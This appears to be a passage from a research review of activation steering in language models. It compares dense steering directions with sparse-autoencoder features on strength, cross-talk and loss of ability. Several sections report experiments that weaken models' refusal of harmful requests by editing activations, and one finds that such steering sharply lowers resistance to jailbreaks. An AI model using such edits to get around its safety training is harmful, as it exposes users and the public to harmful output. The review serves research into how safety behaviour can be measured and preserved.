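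When Braun projected the activations onto directions learned by linear classifiers, even the datasets that steered badly separated almost completely. This separation means little, because the classifiers had only 1,000 activations to separate in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where some direction nearly always separates any two groups. Good steering went with a wide gap between the groups relative to their spread, especially along the steering vector itself.

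In the synthetic experiment from *Signatures of Steerability*, mentioned earlier, each artificial activation had the form

$$x = a\,v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the true direction of the behaviour and the other directions are background features. Only the coefficient $a$ differed on average between positive and negative examples. The experiment varied the gap in $a$, the number of active background features (20 to 120) and the largest overlap allowed between features (0.04 to 0.24). The table gives the rank correlations over 6,000 runs.

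| Measure | Match with the true direction | Active background features | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Average cosine | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

Overlap hardly affects the SNR, then. Widening the gap in $a$ improves both separation and the match, so the 0.91 doesn't mean that separation causes a better match, and the paper calls its results correlational. The experiment also can't show whether overlap affects steering, because it contains no language model to steer. It omits behaviours that depend on several features, since every behaviour in it has exactly one true direction.

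Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways the individual differences vary. It is the paper's closest measure of breadth, although it describes the examples and not the vector they produce. Its correlation with steerability in the real models was between 0.16 and 0.39, but fell to 0.07 after controlling for layer. The correlation was negative for personality datasets and positive for safety datasets. If more varied differences made a vector steer better, one would expect the correlation to be more consistent.

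These results don't rule out broad vectors. If every positive example differed from its negative counterpart by the same 25 features, the differences would be perfectly consistent and the vector would still contain all 25. But the results do count against the idea that a dense vector benefits from messy examples. Ye and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, comes closer to showing cause and effect, because subtracting unrelated content from the vectors improved the steering. Braun, by contrast, tried seven kinds of training prompt and got vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that steered badly with one kind of prompt tended to steer badly with the others, so a poor direction may sometimes result from the behaviour rather than the examples.

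### Features whose labels don't match their effects

Steering with an easily described feature may still change the model's output in unexpected ways. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. Their grid also includes other strengths, combinations of features, and random directions that disturb the activations by a similar amount.

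In Gemma-2-2B, the texts that most activated one feature suggested that it represented disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 97.2% of answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature down reduced this to 61.1%, as expected, but every answer now used a collective "we", up from 5.6%. The text stayed as varied as before. In Qwen3-1.7B, turning a disclaimer feature *up* reduced disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% and replaced them with musings on the nature of thought, but 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive. Among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, no other feature caused such a switch while keeping the text coherent, so it is unclear how common these cases are.

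The grid also includes a small test of breadth without much overlap between features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, whose pairwise cosines were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Adding all three with a coefficient of 500 put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9% of answers to practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe. The philosophy feature alone did so in none of the answers at 500 and in 55.6% at 1,000, where the vector it adds is about as long as the combined one.

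At roughly equal length, three nearly perpendicular features had more effect than one. This only weakly supports the argument for moving several features at once. The experimenters didn't report the same comparison for the other two features, either of which might have done better alone. Both treatments also reduced the text's lexical variety by more than 60%, so the result is more about stray words than coherent writing on a theme.

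Suppressing any one of the three features at a coefficient of −500 left the recipes intact. Suppressing all three together produced answers that kept the layout of a recipe but replaced some of the content with meaningless codes. A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. It found none in 360 answers from five other sets of three features, whose combined directions were about the same length, though those sets damaged the text in other ways. Features can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still substitute for one another.

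Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature even has the same effect from one text to the next. They removed a feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in the model's output scores for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(\hat h^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} d_j\big) - \phi\big(\hat h^{(c)}\big)$$

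Here $c$ is the context, $\hat h^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, and $\phi$ is the rest of the model. Using the reconstruction in both terms keeps the SAE's errors from counting as effects of the feature. If later layers only added up contributions, removing a feature would change the scores in the same direction every time, by an amount that depended on how active the feature was. This rarely happened in three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

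The effects were more orderly for features linked to fixed facts, such as which country a city is in, but even these usually varied along several directions. For features that support operations on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, the effects were mostly scattered. Some of that scatter is unavoidable, because a feature that helps the model copy should raise the score of "enlarged" when that is the word to copy and of some other word when it isn't. Its effect on copying can therefore be steady even though its effect on individual words varies.

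The two groups of features also came from different selection methods. The method for factual features looked specifically for features that control a given fact, which may have favoured orderly effects. Removing a feature within its normal range may also differ from adding a large multiple of it. With those reservations, Hoang and colleagues' results suggest one reason why the geometry of an SAE's decoder predicts steering so roughly. The geometry determines the change at the edited layer, but how later layers process that change depends on the text.

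## Comparisons at equal strength and the cost in side effects

If entanglement itself makes steering strong, dense directions should still outperform sparse features when both steer with equal strength. Few of the comparisons so far test this, since neither AxBench nor Xie compared the methods at the same strength. A fair comparison also has to measure side effects. AxBench's combined score would fall if the model became incoherent, but not if it became worse at maths.

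### Equal size or equal effect

Researchers can compare two steering methods in two ways. They can make both edits the same size relative to the length of the activation and see which changes the behaviour more. Or they can adjust each method until the behaviour changes by the same amount and see which does less damage. These comparisons can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) saw this in one of their experiments on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, reported in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*. They made the model refuse more harmful requests, either by adding a dense refusal direction or by amplifying a set of SAE features linked to refusal. The figures below are percentages of harmful requests answered and of maths problems solved.

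| Size of edit | Harmful requests answered, dense | Harmful requests answered, SAE | Maths, dense | Maths, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 90.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.24 | 36.3 | 17.3 | 67.1 | 51.3 |
| 0.30 | 29.1 | 11.7 | 67.5 | 39.8 |
| 0.47 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 67.7 | 4.1 |

At equal edit size, the SAE features suppress harmful answers more than the dense direction does. But to reduce harmful answers to 30%, the dense direction needs an edit of about 0.30 and lowers the maths score by 3 points, while the SAE features need an edit of only 0.24 and lower it by 19 points. Edit size is therefore a poor proxy for side effects. Fluency is too, because the text stayed coherent with both methods even though the maths score collapsed with the SAE features.

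The result goes against the prediction that dense directions steer more strongly at equal size. It is only weak evidence about breadth, though, because the SAE edit also changed many features at once.

### Matching the layer as well as the size

Most of the experiments weakened refusal rather than strengthening it. Luo and colleagues ranked SAE features by how closely they align with the refusal direction, then removed between 50 and 3,200 of them at one layer. An answer counted as harmful only if a judge model rated it unsafe and it passed a coherence check. As a cross-check, a second judge assessed whether the answer did what the request asked.

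When the dense direction and the SAE edit were matched by effect, they produced harmful answers at statistically indistinguishable rates. The matching makes this expected, so the useful comparison is between their side effects. At the lower of two matched levels, the SAE edit did slightly better than the dense direction on maths and general knowledge. At the higher level it did worse, by 4.7 points on maths and 2.2 on general knowledge.

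In the comparison matched by size, the SAE edit clearly beat the first dense baseline, which steered away from refusal at every layer. But that baseline spread its push over the whole model, with a coefficient of only 0.15 at each layer for a total size of about 0.30, whereas the SAE edit put its full size into a single layer. So the experimenters added two more dense baselines at the SAE's layer. One used the whole refusal direction, and the other used only the part of it that a combination of the selected SAE features can reproduce. The table shows the SAE edit's lead in percentage points, with negative numbers where the dense direction had more effect.

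| Size of edit | Against dense, all layers | Against dense, same layer | Against dense, same layer, features' part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

Only the −0.6 is too small to distinguish from zero. The reversal also appeared in the second judge's scores. At the largest size, the SAE edit lowered the maths score by about 12 points more than the same-layer dense direction did. Matching by effect would also favour the dense direction, which had slightly more effect at a size of 0.20 than the SAE edit had at 0.31.

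The gap widens with edit size because an SAE edit of this kind grows by removing more features, and the later ones have less to do with refusal. A dense edit grows by going further in the same direction. The difference in activity between refused and answered requests averaged 0.53 standard deviations for the top 50 features, 0.13 for the top 800 and 0.01 for those ranked 2,401 to 3,200. Going from 800 features to 1,600 therefore made the SAE edit much larger but added little effect. This is the dilution that the earlier linear calculation predicts, and it affected the sparse method here because that method removed hundreds of features.

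The last two baselines also test pruning at equal size. The selected features can reproduce 68% to 84% of the refusal direction's length, or 46% to 71% of its squared length, depending on their number. Removing the rest of the direction and scaling the remainder back to the original size lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2 to 8 points. This is one of the few results that somewhat favor the conjecture, since something outside several hundred relevant features contributed to the effect. But the removed part was large, and it may contain a few important features that the SAE lacks rather than many small ones.

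The paper still concludes that dense steering is better for adding a behaviour, while removing sparse features is the more precise way to remove one. Its own same-layer comparison on Gemma-2-9B contradicts the claim about removal. The SAE edit had a large lead on Llama-3.1-8B and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but only over the all-layer baseline, which had been misleading on the 9B model.

On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the first judge counted 47.7% of answers as harmful after one SAE edit, and the second counted 0.8%. The edit also lowered maths accuracy by 44 to 50 points more than dense edits of the same size did. It had mostly broken the model, and the first judge had misclassified the output as compliance. Sparse edits can damage larger models too. Removing 1,600 random features from the 9B model hardly affected refusal but lowered maths accuracy from 70% to 38%.

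The results above don't test steering with one feature. Removing a single SAE feature isn't enough to stop this model from refusing. When the experimenters removed the top features one at a time, the model gave harmful answers to at most 4% of requests, and to less than 0.2% on average.

### An equal-budget test on images

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) makes an equal comparison in vision models, where a decoder can turn edited activations back into a picture. These models cut an image into patches, give each patch a vector, and collect information from all the patches in one summary vector. The experimenters edited the patch vectors to raise one SAE feature of the summary vector.

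The dense edit follows the gradient $g$, which gives the feature's sensitivity to every number in the selected patches. The sparse edit picks the few patch features that are both active and influential, and adds up their decoder directions, each weighted by its influence. Both edits have the same total length. For a small edit $\delta$, the target feature changes by about

$$g\cdot\delta = \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

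where $\theta$ is the angle between the edit and the gradient. The gradient itself has $\cos\theta=1$, so no sparse combination of the same small length can raise the feature more. The mathematics alone gives the dense edit the largest initial response.

Yet Gu and colleagues report that the sparse edit gave more stable visual changes and more consistent responses in the target feature. A direction can evidently raise an activation very efficiently without being the best way to change the image. The same caution applies when researchers measure steering in language models by its effect on later activations. But the result is weak evidence about difference-in-means, which averages over many labelled examples, because the gradient was computed for a single image.

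### Features that represent one concept and change several

A sparse feature seems to stand for a single concept, so steering with it should leave other concepts alone. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence had four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and varied how often positive sentiment appeared with science in the training sentences.

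Judged by when they fire, the features looked clean. Most of them predicted only one concept, although a concept was usually spread over several features, and probes needed about ten before they stopped improving. The experimenters then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. With $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in concept $j$ when steering with the feature for concept $i$, they define

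$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ji}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the *other* properties. Selectivity is high if a feature changes only its own concept, and independence is high if only its own feature changes a concept. Average selectivity was as follows, for weak (0.1) and strong (0.9) correlation between positive sentiment and science.

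| Type of SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The four properties have eleven values in total, so each sum covers seven to nine unrelated values. A selectivity of 0.3 means that steering changes the average unrelated value by about 40% as much as the target, and even 0.84 means about 15%. That is a lot of cross-talk for vectors with no breadth. Correlated training sentences don't explain it, because selectivity was higher under strong correlation in four of the six cases and lower in the other two. The language models stayed frozen throughout, so any tendency they had to link concepts was there from the start.

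Mueller and colleagues distinguish disjoint features, which don't interact, from independent features, which don't change each other's concepts. Suppose one feature raises science by 4 and positive sentiment by 1, while another raises positive sentiment by 3 and science by 2. If steering with both raises science by 6 and positive sentiment by 4, the features are disjoint because their effects add up, but they aren't independent because each changes the other's concept. The real features also changed each other's concepts, and adding their separate effects predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case.

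For the SAEs trained on differences, this is close to guaranteed. They edit the final layer, where the linear probes read, and a linear probe's reading of a sum is the sum of its readings. The other SAEs edit a middle layer, so their result is evidence for the earlier linear calculation's assumption that effects add. Effects on the generated text don't necessarily add, though. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's work, for instance, the recipes broke only when all three features were suppressed together.

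When the experimenters chose features by their estimated effect on the probe instead of by what the features detect, steering became much stronger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Choosing features better therefore doesn't fix their poor selectivity. The experiment didn't test a dense direction, so it doesn't show whether one would have done worse.

### Cross-talk from dense directions

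For dense directions, the broadest measurements come from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to hallucinate less, to show less bias or to refuse less, using five methods, and checked 18 datasets for other changes. They score unintended change, which they call entanglement, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2}$$

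where $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target and $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$. The squares stop gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another, so improvements count as cross-talk too. Like any average, the score can hide a bad case. If one dataset out of ten shifts by 40 points and the rest don't move, it comes to only 12.6.

Social behaviour, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, worsened most, with losses of up to 76%. Weakening refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26% in one model and hardly at all in another. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. Reasoning, by contrast, changed by less than 2% on average.

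Siu and colleagues hypothesize that overlap from superposition is the reason, but their experiments don't measure features. Some of their results suggest that overlap can't be the whole explanation, and that how a direction is applied matters as well as which features it contains. Two of the methods build the same kind of difference-in-means direction, but one removes it at every layer, while the other removes it at a single layer and restores the activation's usual level along it. When used to weaken refusal, the single-layer version had more effect per unit of cross-talk on both models that allow the comparison, by 9.68 to 4.62 on Qwen. For bias, the order was reversed.

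Applying the edit only to prompts that resemble the intended ones also reduced cross-talk, often with no loss of effect. Leaving out a filter that rejects disruptive settings more than doubled cross-talk in many cases. These ratios are limited because they don't compare methods at equal effect. One method scored above 7 on bias while hardly reducing it, because it hardly changed anything else.

Difference-in-means directions worked well on Llama-3.1-8B in *SteeringSafety*, but Luo and colleagues' dense direction barely weakened refusal in the same model at any strength. They attribute this to how the model represents refusal. Given the *SteeringSafety* result, the cause is more likely how they built or applied their direction, which is another reason not to count their Llama result in favor of sparse features.

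### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Steering a model's refusal can look harmless until someone tests the model with harder prompts. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* divides specificity into three parts. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means that it still does so when the prompts are unlike those used to build the vector.

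Researchers steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. On Llama-3.1-8B, a difference-in-means direction raised the share of such requests answered from 84% to 92%. The model kept its general ability, and its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%. But when a jailbreak prompt preceded the harmful requests, the safety score fell from 55% to 27%. The dense and trained directions all showed this pattern to some degree, even when their training examples included correct refusals. This is probably because jailbreaks move a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless ones, and steering makes the model more willing to answer anything in that region.

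Removing the overlap between the directions for mistaken and justified refusals reduces the loss of safety a little at most. One of the methods does this by subtracting from the mistaken-refusal direction whatever part lies along the other, which leaves the two perpendicular. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 28 for plain difference-in-means. Some of that improvement may come from weaker steering, since three of the four models also answered fewer harmless requests with this method.

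### What feature steering costs in general ability

Goyal and Daumé left out SAE steering, partly because earlier work had found that it can degrade a model's abilities. Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering on Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, reported unpredictable side effects and a loss of coherence at extreme settings. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into an edit of several SAE features. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU exam questions under each of 14 such requests, explaining their reasoning, and a judge model scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

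| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but with large side effects. When it steered the smaller model to be educational, the model answered only 24.7% of questions correctly, about what guessing would give with four options. On that model, combining Auto Steer with a prompt worked better than Auto Steer alone on all three measures, so the strength of the effect doesn't fully explain the damage. Part of the loss in accuracy may be due to formatting, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

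It would be unfair to compare these losses of 12 to 18 points with the changes of under 2% in reasoning from dense steering. *SteeringSafety* searched over layers and strengths and discarded settings that disturbed ordinary text too much, whereas Sprejer and colleagues used one default strength. A weaker setting might have kept most of the effect and lost much less accuracy. The tool also edits several features at once, so the figures don't show how much accuracy the model would lose if only one feature were edited.

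### When cross-talk matters

Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on the purpose of the steering. Someone who wants a warmer or more humorous assistant expects its vocabulary, answer length and choice of examples to change together. Steering for such a trait should therefore move many features at once, and it would be odd to object that a humour vector also made the text more informal. But they would probably still object if the assistant started to agree with everything or made arithmetic mistakes, so even a broad trait needs a few tests of behaviour that should stay the same.

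A narrow edit can tolerate far fewer side effects. An edit meant to stop a model refusing harmless questions fails if it also weakens justified refusals, and a vector that reduces hallucination isn't much use to a news service if it also shifts the model's politics. In Nguyen and colleagues' negation experiment, single features changed the "not" and left the rest intact about as reliably as dense directions did. That is a good reason to try a sparse feature first for a narrow edit, but the feature still needs testing, since the tense and sentiment features in Mueller and colleagues' experiment also looked narrow until someone steered with them.
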